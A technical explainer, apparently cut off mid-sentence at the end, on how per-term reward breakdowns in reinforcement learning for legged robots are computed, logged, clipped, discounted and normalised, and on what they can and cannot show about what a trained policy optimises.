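# Diagnosing what a reinforcement-learning policy optimises from per-term reward breakdowns

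## Rewards made of several terms, and the questions a breakdown can answer

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, the environment (for robots, usually a physics simulator) returns a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to raise later scores. For walking robots and simulated bodies, the score is usually a weighted sum of several quantities, such as forward speed, energy use and staying upright, and training software can usually report each one separately. A per-term breakdown shows how much each quantity contributed to the score, averaged over many runs. Engineers use breakdowns to find out why a robot walks badly or what changed between two training runs, and sometimes to judge what a trained controller is actually optimising. Breakdowns give much weaker support for that last use than for the other two.

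### Policies, episodes and returns

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to its actions. A legged robot might observe its joint angles and body velocity, and its actions might be joint torques. An *episode* is one run, from a starting state until a fall, a success or a time limit ends it. At each time step $t$ the environment produces a *reward* $r_t$, a single number, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

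Many learning algorithms work with a *discounted return*, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. When $\gamma$ is 1, the discounted return equals the plain return. Starting positions vary from episode to episode and many policies choose their actions partly at random, so engineers look at the *expected* return, which they estimate by averaging over episodes.

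### Why the parts add up

A *reward term* is one of the separately defined quantities that go into the reward, and its *weight* is the number that multiplies it before the addition. With $m$ terms, the composite reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, r_i(s,a).$$

Put this into the definition of the return, swap the order of the two sums, and take the expectation under a fixed policy $\pi$:

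$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big].$$

The expected return therefore equals the weighted sum of the expected per-term returns, because expectation is linear. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, whether or not the parts are correlated, so the identity holds for a running robot even though its speed and effort normally rise together. It also holds for episodes of varying length if every reward after the end of an episode counts as zero.

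MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the corresponding result for predictions of future reward from a given state and action. They point out that the assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because each term may be a non-linear function of the state. But the identity does require the terms to be added, so if a designer multiplies two terms or clips the total, the per-term numbers no longer add up to the reward the algorithm received.

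Because the weights sit outside the expectations, anyone with the unweighted per-term returns for a fixed policy can compute what that policy would score under different weights. This calculation doesn't show how a new policy trained under those weights would behave, which MacGlashan and colleagues list among the limitations of their method.

Splitting a return by term shows what the reward was for, while splitting it by time step shows when the reward arrived.

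### The usual kinds of term

Most locomotion rewards draw on a small stock of terms, which differ mainly in what the designer wants from them.

*Task terms* measure how well the robot does its intended job. MacGlashan and colleagues describe two standard simulated tasks whose task terms differ in timing. Bipedal Walker rewards forward progress at each step, while Lunar Lander rewards a successful landing, which comes only at the end.

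*Survival terms* pay a constant amount for every step on which the robot has not fallen.

*Effort and smoothness penalties* charge for large torques, fuel, mechanical power, or feet that hit the ground hard.

*Shaping terms* reward intermediate states that the designer expects to lead to completing the task. In Lunar Lander, they reward staying upright, moving towards the pad, moving slowly, and touching down with each of the two legs. Bipedal Walker has one that discourages head movement.

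*Terminal terms* pay or charge a lump sum once, when the episode ends in success or failure.

A recent quadruped reward combines most of these. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) trains a single policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal-D on 13 kinds of terrain, with +50 for reaching the commanded goal and −50 for a drop or for touching the ground with the body. The per-step terms are small by comparison:

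| Per-step quantity | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Mechanical power (joint torque times joint speed, absolute values summed) | −0.001 |
| Deviation of the joints from a nominal posture | −0.05 |
| Squared vertical speed of a foot at touchdown | −0.25 |
| Hard contacts by parts other than the feet | −0.05 |
| Motion aligned with the robot's forward direction | +0.3 |

The alignment term is meant to discourage the robot from walking backwards to its goal, and the designers switch it off within the first 500 steps of training. A list of terms and weights can therefore be accurate for only part of training.

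Weights are hard to interpret on their own because the terms have different units. The weight of −0.001 on power is much smaller than the −0.25 on touchdown speed, but it multiplies a power draw of tens of watts for a walking robot of this size. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, measured an average of 78.1 watts for a learned controller on an earlier ANYmal. At that power, if the published formula is applied as written, the penalty would subtract about 0.08 per step, and about 640 steps of walking would cancel the terminal success reward.

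The physics of the task does not determine the weights either. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the widely used Gymnasium library of simulated tasks, advises users who bring their own robot model to set the control-cost weight to 0 while prototyping and raise it as needed. The worked example in its *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* loads an ANYmal model with a weight of 0.001, while the default for the library's own four-legged robot is 0.5.

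### Two Ant policies with the same return

That default robot is the Ant, a simulated quadruped 75 centimetres tall with eight motorised joints, whose task is to move in the positive $x$ direction. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, the reward at each step in the current version, Ant-v5, is the sum of four terms with these defaults:

- survival: +1 on every step on which the robot is "healthy";
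- forward: +1 times the velocity along $x$, in metres per second;
- control: −0.5 times the sum of the squared torque commands, each of which lies between −1 and 1;
- contact: −0.0005 times the sum of the squared contact forces, after clipping.

The robot counts as healthy while its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the ground, so a very high jump ends the episode just as a fall does. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The environment returns each reward term as well as the total.

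The numbers for the following two policies are invented for illustration. Policy A applies no torque and stands still for the whole episode. Policy B runs for 400 steps at an average of 2 metres per second and then falls. The example omits the contact cost, which under the defaults could subtract at most 0.039 per step, or 39 over a full episode.

| | Policy A (stands) | Policy B (runs, then falls) |
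| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 1,000 | 400 |
| Survival | 1,000 | 400 |
| Forward | 0 | 800 |
| Control | 0 | −200 |
| Return | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The breakdown, unlike the total, readily distinguishes a robot that never moves from one that covers 40 metres in 20 seconds and then collapses. It also gives a rough idea of how hard policy B drove the robot. A control total of −200 over 400 steps means that the squared torque commands summed to about 1 per step, out of a possible 8, so the robot was running well inside its limits when it fell.

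The survival entry understates how much reward policy B lost by falling. It is 600 lower than policy A's, but if policy B had kept running in the same way to step 1,000, it would have collected a further 1,500 in forward reward and survival net of control, for a return of 2,500. A fall cuts off every term at once, and the survival row shows only the lost survival reward. The comparison between the policies also depends on the weights. Doubling the forward weight would raise policy B's score to 1,800 and leave policy A's at 1,000, with no change in how either robot moves.

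The tie also depends on using undiscounted returns. Suppose policy B collects its reward evenly, at 2.5 per step, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. From the start of the episode, policy A's discounted return is about 100 and policy B's is about 246, made up of 98 for survival, 196 for forward motion and −49 for control. At that discount, a fall 400 steps away has little effect on the return. An algorithm that maximises discounted return would favour policy B by a wide margin, although a table of undiscounted returns shows the two as equal.

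Splitting the reward differently can change what an entry means. Farama Foundation's *mo ant*, a version of the Ant for research on several objectives at once, returns the reward as a list with separate entries for velocity along $x$, velocity along $y$ and, optionally, control cost. Its designers add the survival reward and the contact cost to every entry, so a user who gives two of the entries a weight of 1 counts survival twice.

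### Standing still in practice

Policy A is invented, but researchers have trained policies like it. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies for several simulated robots by randomly perturbing the policy's parameters and moving towards the perturbations that scored well. Several of the robots earned a survival bonus, and with this bonus the search found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. The researchers attribute this to the bonus discouraging policies that fall early, because a search has to pass through some of those before it finds one that walks.

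The bonus had also made the totals misleading. The Humanoid robot in that benchmark received 5 per step for staying up, so standing still for 1,000 steps earned it 5,000, minus a small penalty for effort. Earlier papers had used returns of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds of success. Standing still was enough to pass the first and nearly reach the second. Mania and colleagues called such thresholds meaningless for locomotion and used 6,000 instead. Listing the survival bonus separately would have made the problem easy to see.

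The best size for the bonus is less clear. Mania and colleagues subtracted it entirely during training. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a two-legged walker, using a different simulator, PyBullet, and a standard algorithm called TD3. A bonus of 1 worked best by a clear margin. Without a bonus, the policies could not find a basic walking gait and fell forward, and when the bonus was too large they stood still. The results for zero probably differ because the learning methods and simulators differ, and neither result supports a general rule. Both papers report that a large survival bonus can produce a robot that does nothing but survive. A designer could not have predicted the outcome from the list of weights alone, because whether the same bonus helped or hindered training depended on the learner.

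### Three questions inside "what does it optimise?"

People who ask what a policy optimises may want to know any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

**Which signal trained the policy?** Answering this requires looking at the training code and its settings. The reported reward is often a poor guide, because clipping, discounting and normalisation may make it differ from the *training signal*, the quantity that the algorithm uses to update the policy. Mania and colleagues, for example, removed the survival bonus for training and put it back for evaluation, so that their scores would be comparable with other people's. Their best Humanoid policies averaged over 11,500, and up to 5,000 of that came from the survival bonus, which had played no part in any update. Even with an accurate breakdown of those scores, a reader would have been wrong to conclude that the policy had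 learned to collect the bonus.

**Which behaviours changed?** Answering this requires comparing two policies, or one policy at two stages of training, under the same conditions. A breakdown helps by narrowing a change in the total reward down to speed, effort, falls or something else. It measures these changes in units of reward, but physical units are sometimes more useful. Hwangbo and colleagues compared their learned controller with the best existing hand-designed one on the same robot with the same velocity commands. The learned controller's average speed error was 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the hand-designed one, and its average torque was 8.23 newton-metres, compared with 11.7. These measurements don't require a reward function, so they can also be used for the hand-designed controller, which never had one.

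**Which objective has the policy learned?** The *learned objective* is the goal that best explains what a trained policy does, including in situations unlike its training. Policy A's breakdown (survival 1,000, forward 0, control 0) is what one would expect from a policy that pursues staying upright, using no torque, or staying in the same place. Averaging over more undisturbed episodes would not distinguish these objectives, but pushing the robot from the side might. A policy that pursues staying upright should use torque to recover its balance, one that pursues using no torque should let the robot topple, and one that pursues staying in place should walk back to where it started.

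## How each term is computed, logged and turned into a training signal

To find out which signal trained a policy, an engineer has to trace each reward term through the code to both the log, which shows it as a line such as "torques: −0.05", and the learning algorithm. The logged value and the training signal start from the same numbers, but the code soon processes them differently, and the differences can be large enough to reverse the conclusion someone draws from a breakdown.

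### From a reward function to a line in the log

Many legged-robot projects train with legged_gym, an open-source code base that simulates thousands of robots in parallel, or with code derived from it. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the guide to one such derivative, prints most of the routine:

1. At start-up, the code reads the list of weights, deletes every term whose weight is zero, and multiplies the remaining weights by $dt$, the length of one control step in seconds.
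2. At each step it calls every remaining reward function, multiplies the result by the scaled weight, and adds the product in two places: to the robot's reward for that step, and to a running total for that term.
3. If the designer has switched on an option called `only_positive_rewards`, the code replaces a negative reward for the step with zero. It leaves the running totals alone.
4. When episodes end, the code averages each term's running total over the robots whose episodes have just ended, divides by the maximum episode length in seconds, and writes the result to the log.

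*Deep Dive*, a set of third-party notes on a similar library, mjlab, works through a single step with $dt = 0.02$, which is 50 control steps per second. A speed-tracking function returns 0.8 and has a weight of 1, so it adds 0.8 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.016 to the reward. A torque function returns 100 and has a weight of −0.0002, so it adds −0.0004. Over a full 20-second episode at these values, the totals would be 16 and −0.4, and dividing by the episode length in seconds gives logged values of 0.8 and −0.02. The multiplication by $dt$ and the division by seconds cancel, so for a full-length episode the log shows each function's average output times its weight.

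In the mjlab code that *Deep Dive* prints, the reward manager skips any term with zero weight, so that term's running total stays at zero. An engineer who sets the energy weight to zero, to see how the robot walks without an energy penalty, therefore loses the record of what the energy term would have been in that run. mjlab can separately record such quantities as *diagnostic metrics*, without rewarding them. These metrics have no weight and no factor of $dt$, and mjlab averages them over the episode.

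Multiplying by $dt$ is meant to make rewards independent of the control rate. According to mjlab's *Rewards* page, a task then has the same expected return at 50 steps per second as at 200, because each step contributes proportionally less at the higher rate. This holds for continuous quantities, such as torque or speed error, but not for two common kinds of term.

When weights are multiplied by the step length $dt$, the penalty for a one-off event depends on the step rate. A fall happens on a single step, so a fall penalty with a weight of −10 subtracts 0.2, not the 10 a designer might expect, at 50 steps per second, and 0.05 at 200. LeggedGym-Ex scales its termination weight by $dt$ along with all the others, and its guide suggests a weight between −1 and −10.

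The other is a penalty on the squared difference between successive actions, which both libraries use to discourage jerky motion. If the robot makes the same smooth movement at four times the control rate, each difference is about a quarter as large, so the logged penalty falls by a factor of about sixteen.

LeggedGym-Ex also suggests a debugging function that prints each term's unweighted mean and spread by calling all the reward functions a second time. This is harmless for most terms, but the function that rewards long steps also tracks how long each foot has been in the air, and it adds $dt$ to that time on every call. An extra call every hundred steps, as in the guide's example, hardly matters, but an extra call on every step would roughly double the recorded air time.

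### Dividing by the maximum length or the actual length

LeggedGym-Ex divides each term's total reward over an episode by the maximum episode length, even if the robot didn't last that long. mjlab's documentation says it divides by "the episode duration", which makes the logged value a reward per second that can be compared between episodes of different lengths. The same policies can rank in opposite orders under the two conventions.

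Suppose, with invented numbers, that episodes last at most 20 seconds. Policy C walks for the full 20 seconds and incurs a torque penalty of −0.10 per second. Policy D incurs −0.20 per second and falls after 5 seconds.

| Torque penalty | Policy C | Policy D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episode length | 20 s | 5 s |
| Episode total | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| Total divided by maximum length | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Total divided by actual length | −0.10 | −0.20 |

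Policy D doubled its torque penalty per second and then fell over, but the penalty appears to have halved in a log that divides each term's total by the maximum episode length.

The general relation is short. Write $T$ for how long the episode lasted, $S_i$ for the total of term $i$, and $\rho_i$ for its average rate per second. Then

$$S_i = \rho_i\,T, \qquad \frac{S_i}{T_{\max}} = \rho_i \cdot \frac{T}{T_{\max}}.$$

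Dividing by the actual length gives $\rho_i$, while dividing by the maximum length gives $\rho_i$ times the fraction of the episode that the robot survived. From policy C to policy D, the rate doubles and the fraction drops to a quarter, so the entry halves. Falling earlier shrinks every penalty and every positive term, so in a batch of early falls, energy use, smoothness and collisions often all appear to improve while tracking reward drops.

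The maximum-length convention is still useful because its entries show how much each term contributed to the return. Unless clipping changes the reward, they add up to the return divided by a constant, consistent with the identity for expected returns. Rates measure how the robot behaved while it was upright, and they don't split the return this way when episode lengths vary. For example, a policy that tracks its commanded speed perfectly for 5 seconds and then falls has the same tracking rate as one that tracks it perfectly for 20 seconds, but it collects a quarter of the reward. Anyone who also logs the average episode length can recover a rate from the maximum-length entries.

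Documentation doesn't always make clear which convention a library follows. Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.managers* page documents the reward manager of NVIDIA's robot-learning framework, whose design mjlab adopted. It describes the output at a reset as the "episodic sum" of each term and mentions no divisor, so the convention has to be checked in the source code of the installed version. Even mjlab's phrase could conceivably mean the configured length of an episode. The documentation for PyTorch's *RewardSum*, which keeps running totals for several rewards at once, describes plain sums with no division.

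A quick way to check the scaling without reading source code is to give a fixed policy a survival reward of 1 per second and look at an episode that ends after 5 of a possible 20 seconds. The log will show about 1 if the library divides by the actual length, 0.25 if it divides by the maximum, and 5 if it doesn't divide. If the library doesn't multiply by $dt$, the logged value will reflect the number of steps instead of seconds.

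### Which episodes get into the average

The average in the log covers only episodes that have ended. NVIDIA's AnymalTerrain task, which trains the ANYmal quadruped on rough ground and is available in the Rofunc library, updates its per-term log entries only in the function that resets robots. If no robot resets on a step, the old entries stay in place, and if one robot resets, the entries come from that robot's episode alone. If the training script then averages the entries over steps, that single episode gets the same weight as the average of two hundred episodes that end on the same step.

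RLlib, Ray's reinforcement-learning library, smooths the return it reports by averaging over the most recent 100 completed episodes, according to a reply in the Ray forum thread *Constant episode_reward_mean over training, even setting horizon parameter*. If no episode finishes during a round of data collection, the average doesn't change, so a flat line can mean that the log has no new data.

Averaging over finished episodes distorts a breakdown most at the start of a run. If all the robots start together and the limit is 20 seconds, every episode that finishes in the first 20 seconds ended early, so the log for that period covers only failures, even if most robots are still walking. Long episodes also enter the log late. If the algorithm updates the policy every 25 steps, the totals for a 1,000-step episode mix 40 versions of the policy, while those for a 50-step episode reflect roughly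 the current one.

A less obvious effect persists throughout training when some robots have a harder job than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the robots walk on flat ground, last 20 seconds and pay a torque penalty of −0.10 per second. The other half climb stairs, fall after 5 seconds and pay −0.20 per second. In any 20 seconds each stair-climbing robot finishes four episodes, while each robot on flat ground finishes one, so four fifths of the finished episodes come from the stairs. Three reasonable averages then give three answers:

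- The mean total divided by the maximum length is −0.06.
- The mean of the per-episode rates is −0.18.
- The total penalty divided by the total walking time is −0.15.

Only the last figure is an average over all the time the robots were running. It can also be recovered from the maximum-length log by multiplying by the maximum episode length of 20 seconds and dividing by the mean length of 8 seconds, which gives −0.06 × 20 / 8 = −0.15. It can't be recovered from the mean of the per-episode rates, because that mean weights a 5-second episode the same as a 20-second one.

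A *curriculum*, a schedule that makes the task harder as the policy improves, also affects the breakdown. In AnymalTerrain, a robot moves up a level at its next reset if it has travelled more than half the length of its patch of terrain. It moves down if it has covered less than a quarter of the distance it would have travelled in a full episode at its commanded speed. As the policy gets better, more robots face steeper ground, where they will tend to use more torque and track their commands less well. A policy can therefore improve at every level of difficulty while every entry in its breakdown gets worse.

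The task logs the average terrain level next to the reward terms, which are hard to interpret without it. The average level can drop when the policy has become very good, because robots that clear the hardest row go back to the easiest one, and this lowers the average once enough of them succeed.

The weights can also change during a run. Isaac Lab has a function that replaces a term's configuration, including its weight, while the program is running, and the quadruped reward from *A Balanced Data Diet* drops one of its terms early in training. Each logged value is the term's unweighted value multiplied by its weight, so it can jump when the weight changes even if the robot's behaviour stays the same. Recording the unweighted value, or at least the history of the weights, makes it possible to tell a change in weight from a change in behaviour.

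### Clipping the total at zero

The problems so far come from how the log summarises the reward. The `only_positive_rewards` option changes the reward itself, after the code has added each term to its running total.

Designers replace negative reward totals with zero to remove an incentive for the robot to fall over. Early in training, the robot flails about and its penalties outweigh its tracking reward, so the total is negative on almost every step. Each additional second then lowers the return, and the policy with the highest return falls over at once. A survival bonus also removes this incentive, but it risks producing the motionless policies that Mania and colleagues found.

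The price is that the logged terms no longer add up to the reward that the algorithm received. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's terms sum to +1.0 per second for half of the time and −0.6 per second for the other half. The logged terms add up to an average of +0.2 per second. The algorithm received +1.0 and 0 in alternation, an average of +0.5. In general

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, r)] \;\ge\; \max(0, \mathbb{E}[r]),$$

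with a gap whenever the reward is sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

If the robot's collisions get worse during the bad half, so that the sum there falls from −0.6 to −2.0, the logged total drops from +0.2 to −0.5 and the logged collision penalty grows clearly, but the algorithm still receives +0.5. On a step where the total is already below zero, a further penalty does not change that step's reward, so the policy has no incentive to avoid it unless it affects what happens later in the episode. An engineer who sees the collision penalty growing might wrongly conclude that the policy is trading collisions for speed.

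The mismatch is larger in AnymalTerrain. Its code adds up 13 terms, clips the sum at zero, and then adds a termination reward or penalty if the episode ended for any reason other than the time limit. The algorithm therefore receives the full fall penalty, which is the only term that can make the reward negative. But the code keeps running totals for only the 13 terms, so the log includes penalties that the clip removed and omits the fall penalty.

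This is easy to fix by also logging the total reward passed to the algorithm. The difference between that total and the sum of the terms shows how much clipping and unlogged terms change the reward. It also helps to log the share of steps on which the clip was active. If the share is 1%, the breakdown is nearly exact, but if it is 40%, the penalty entries are much less informative than they appear.

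### Discounting and the bonus for randomness

Most training code reports undiscounted totals even when the algorithm maximises a discounted return. According to Ray's documentation, RLlib computes an episode's return as a simple sum, "neglecting the discount factor".

The effect is largest for events near the end of an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of −10 for a fall at step 500 is worth

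$$-10 \times 0.99^{500} \approx -0.07$$

from the start of the episode. Compare it with a steady torque penalty of −0.004 per step (both figures invented). In the undiscounted log the fall costs 10 and the torque 2, so the fall looks five times as important. Seen from the first step, the discounted torque penalty is about −0.40, six times the discounted cost of the fall.

The algorithm still learns from the fall, because it evaluates actions at every step of the episode, not only the first, and 50 steps before the fall the penalty is still worth about −6. The policy gets a strong signal about the last stumble but almost none about a choice of gait several hundred steps earlier that made the stumble likely. The undiscounted log can't show this, because it records −10 wherever in the episode the fall occurred.

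A discounted breakdown is easy to compute by working backwards from the end of the episode. Each term's discounted total at step $t$ is its reward at $t$ plus $\gamma$ times its discounted total at $t+1$. Averaging these totals over all steps reflects what the updates responded to better than using only the first step's total.

Discounting also undoes part of the intended effect of multiplying by $dt$. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, which is 2 seconds at 50 steps per second but only half a second at 200. Raising the control rate without changing $\gamma$ therefore shortens the policy's horizon, although the undiscounted totals in the log look the same. Keeping the horizon at 2 seconds at the higher rate would take a $\gamma$ of about 0.9975.

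Many algorithms also give the policy a bonus for acting randomly, so that it keeps exploring. They measure randomness by *entropy*, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more actions. Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous control, adds a multiple of the entropy to the reward at every step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice for legged robots, typically includes an entropy bonus in the function it optimises, alongside the reward. In both cases the learning algorithm computes the bonus outside the environment, so it does not appear in the breakdown. A policy may track somewhat worse because the bonus keeps it random, and the reward terms will show only the worse tracking. The breakdown will usually also change if the engineer switches off the randomness for evaluation.

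### Rewards that multiply their terms

Clipping and discounting change how much each term counts, but an engineer can correct for both with better logging. However, a reward that multiplies its terms cannot be broken down into a sum of per-term contributions. Several tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated control problems, use such rewards so that a robot earns little for speed unless it is also upright.

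Legged-robot work uses products too. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining*, trained policies for flips and for manoeuvres in which a quadruped pushes off a wall. In the first stage of training, on a simplified model of the robot, the reward is

$$r = \Big(1 + \sum r_{\text{pos}}\Big) \times \Big(\sum r_{\text{neg}}\Big).$$

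The paper calls the two groups the positive and negative components. The positive ones presumably include the terms for tracking a target position, orientation and velocity, and the negative ones the terms that discourage excessive actions. Most of the paper's terms are exponentials that stay above zero and shrink as the quantity inside them grows. If the action terms follow that pattern, the second bracket scales the first by a factor between nearly zero and its maximum, so an extreme action reduces the contribution of everything in the first bracket. Negative values in the second bracket would instead make better tracking lower the reward.

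One problem with logging the two brackets separately and reading them like ordinary terms is that the reward doesn't determine how to divide a gain between them. Call the brackets $P$ and $N$, and suppose that a new policy raises $P$ from 1 to 2 and $N$ from 0.5 to 1, so that the reward $PN$ rises from 0.5 to 2. If we raise $P$ first, $P$ accounts for 0.5 of the gain and $N$ for 1.0. If we raise $N$ first, $N$ accounts for 0.5 and $P$ for 1.0.

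The second problem is that averages of the brackets don't determine the average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[PN] = \mathbb{E}[P]\,\mathbb{E}[N] + \operatorname{Cov}(P, N).$$

As an invented example, suppose $P$ alternates between 2 and 1 while $N$ alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. Their averages are 1.5 and 0.5 whether or not the high values coincide, but the average reward is 0.95 if they do and 0.55 if they don't. Two policies can therefore have identical entries for both brackets while one earns over 70% more reward than the other. This can't happen when the reward is a sum of terms, because of the identity for expected returns.

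When a reward is the product of several factors, it is probably most useful to log each factor, the total, and the physical quantities behind the factors. An engineer can then say that the actions became gentler and the tracking improved, without claiming to know how much each contributed to the return.

### Advantages, and several rewards under one normalisation

PPO and related algorithms convert the reward, even if it is a plain, unclipped sum, into an *advantage* before updating the policy. The advantage is the difference between how well an action turned out and how well the algorithm expected things to turn out. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

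A breakdown of averages shows how much of each reward the policy collects, but because the expectation is subtracted, the updates depend on how much each reward varies with what the policy does. If every robot survives for the full 20 seconds, a survival bonus contributes nothing to the differences between episodes, even though it may be the largest entry in the log.

Training code often goes on to divide the advantages by their standard deviation, to keep the updates at a steady size. Researchers have studied what this does to a reward with several terms mainly in language models, where the "policy" is the model, an episode is a written response, and the terms might be correctness, format and length. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of responses to the same prompt, adds up the rewards of each response, and computes

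$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

over the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this can erase distinctions that the reward terms were there to make.

Their simplest case has two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, so each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. Totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of (−0.7071, 0.7071). When one response meets neither requirement, the other gets the same credit for meeting both as for meeting one. For any totals $a < b$, each lies $(b-a)/2$ from the mean and the standard deviation is $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$, so the advantages are $\pm 1/\sqrt{2}$ and the update is the same whether the totals differ by 0.01 or by 2.

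Larger groups preserve more information, but one term can then crowd out the rest. As *Decomposer* (2026) notes in its account of the method, terms with high variance can dominate the advantage even when the designer has given the others substantial weight. Here is an invented group of four responses, with one reward worth 0 or 10 and another worth 0 or 1:

| Response | Large reward | Small reward | Total | Advantage |
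| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.78 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |

Earning the large reward raises the advantage by about 1.7, and earning the small one raises it by about 0.17. Training still pushes the model away from Response 2, even though it satisfies the second requirement. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a further problem that arises when one reward goes up as the other goes down. The totals then hardly vary, so the standard deviation in the denominator approaches zero, and dividing by it turns what may be noise into large advantages.

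Liu and colleagues' remedy, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the sum over the whole training batch. In the two-response case, totals of (0, 2) now give advantages of (−1.4142, 1.4142) before that last step, twice those for (0, 1). In the four-response example, the two rewards count equally.

GDPO can still miss differences between responses. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses in which the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. They claim that GDPO would give non-zero values, but with equal weights it also gives zero. The second reward is one minus the first, so its normalised values are the exact negatives of the first's, and they cancel in the sum. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to a constant.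 Getting non-zero advantages takes unequal weights or a third reward.

The experiments are more persuasive than that example. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Over five runs, GDPO reached higher values of both rewards than GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a change some other groups had made for different reasons. This version matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to converge on the format reward, which has a much smaller range. On AIME, a mathematics competition, two models trained with GDPO scored up to 6.3% and 2.3% higher than with GRPO while keeping more of their answers short. These results come from the team that designed GDPO, and they don't show how large the effect would be for a walking robot trained with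 PPO, where the grouping and the expected values work differently.

Separate normalisation also removes any emphasis the designer built into the original reward scales. If one reward ranges up to 10 because it matters ten times as much, GDPO removes that emphasis unless the designer restores it through the weights. Safety is an obvious concern. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains language models to act as caregivers, treats safety as one of five rewards in its GDPO comparison. It notes that a conversation with a goal score of 8 and a safety violation could still rank above a safe conversation with a score of 5.

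Raising a weight may not help much either. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often optimises mainly for the easy one, whatever the weights. They had more success granting the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold. This multiplies the easier reward by 0 or 1, which complicates the breakdown as any product does. If a model receives its length reward only on correct answers, the length entry will rise when the model gets more answers right, even if its answers are no shorter.

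For rewards that are simply added and then normalised together, there is a breakdown that matches the training signal better than the usual table of averages. The share of the variation in the total $r$ that comes from term $i$ is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i r_i,\, r)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)},$$

and the shares of all the terms add up to 1. In the four-response example the average rewards are 5 and 0.5, so a table of averages would credit the small reward with 9% of the total. Its share of the variation is 1%. A share can also be negative, when a term tends to be low in the responses that score well overall. For a robot, the same calculation over a batch of episodes would give a survival bonus a share of zero if no robot fell, however large its entry in the log.

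## Physical measures behind the reward terms in locomotion and control

Looking at the physical quantity behind each logged value, such as a speed error in metres per second or a power in watts, helps an engineer work out what the robot did. Knowing how the code produced the value is not enough to tell.

The table lists the usual formulas. At joint $j$, $\tau_j$ is the torque, $\dot q_j$ the speed, $\ddot q_j$ the acceleration and $a_j$ the policy's action. The indicator $c_k$ is 1 while foot $k$ touches the ground and 0 otherwise, and $\hat g_x$ and $\hat g_y$ are the forward and sideways components of the unit gravity vector in the robot's frame.

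| Measure | Usual formula | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear velocity error | $\lVert v_{xy} - v_{xy}^{\text{cmd}} \rVert$ | m/s |
| Angular velocity error | $\lvert \omega_z - \omega_z^{\text{cmd}} \rvert$ | rad/s |
| Fall rate | falls / episodes | none |
| Survival time | time until a fall or the time limit | s |
| Squared torque | $\sum_j \tau_j^2$ | (N·m)² |
| Mechanical power | $\sum_j \lvert \tau_j \dot q_j \rvert$ | W |
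| Cost of transport | energy / (weight × distance) | none |
| Joint acceleration | $\sum_j \ddot q_j^2$ | rad²/s⁴ |
| Action rate | $\sum_j (a_{j,t} - a_{j,t-1})^2$ | depends on action scaling |
| Foot slip | $\sum_k c_k \lVert v_k^{\text{foot}} \rVert$ | m/s |
| Foot air time | time from lift-off to touchdown, often minus a threshold | s |
| Body orientation | $\hat g_x^2 + \hat g_y^2$ | none |
| Task success | share of trials that meet a criterion | none |

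### Turning a tracking score back into a speed error

Designers rarely reward the velocity error directly. They usually pass it through an exponential,

$$r = \exp(-e^2/\sigma),$$

which is 1 for perfect tracking and falls towards 0 as the error $e$ grows. With $\sigma = 0.25$, errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 m/s score 0.96, 0.37 and 0.02. Solving for the error gives

$$e = \sqrt{-\sigma \ln r},$$

so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a steady error of about 0.42 m/s.

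The log records an average score, however, and very different robots can average 0.5. One might always be 0.42 m/s too slow. Another might track perfectly half the time and stand still the other half, scoring almost zero when the command is 1.5 m/s. The second robot's root-mean-square (RMS) error is 1.06 m/s, and it probably has trouble with particular commands or terrain. If the log divides the summed score by the maximum episode length, a robot that tracks perfectly but falls halfway through also averages 0.5.

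The inversion still gives a bound. The score is a convex function of the squared error, so by Jensen's inequality the average score $\bar r$ satisfies

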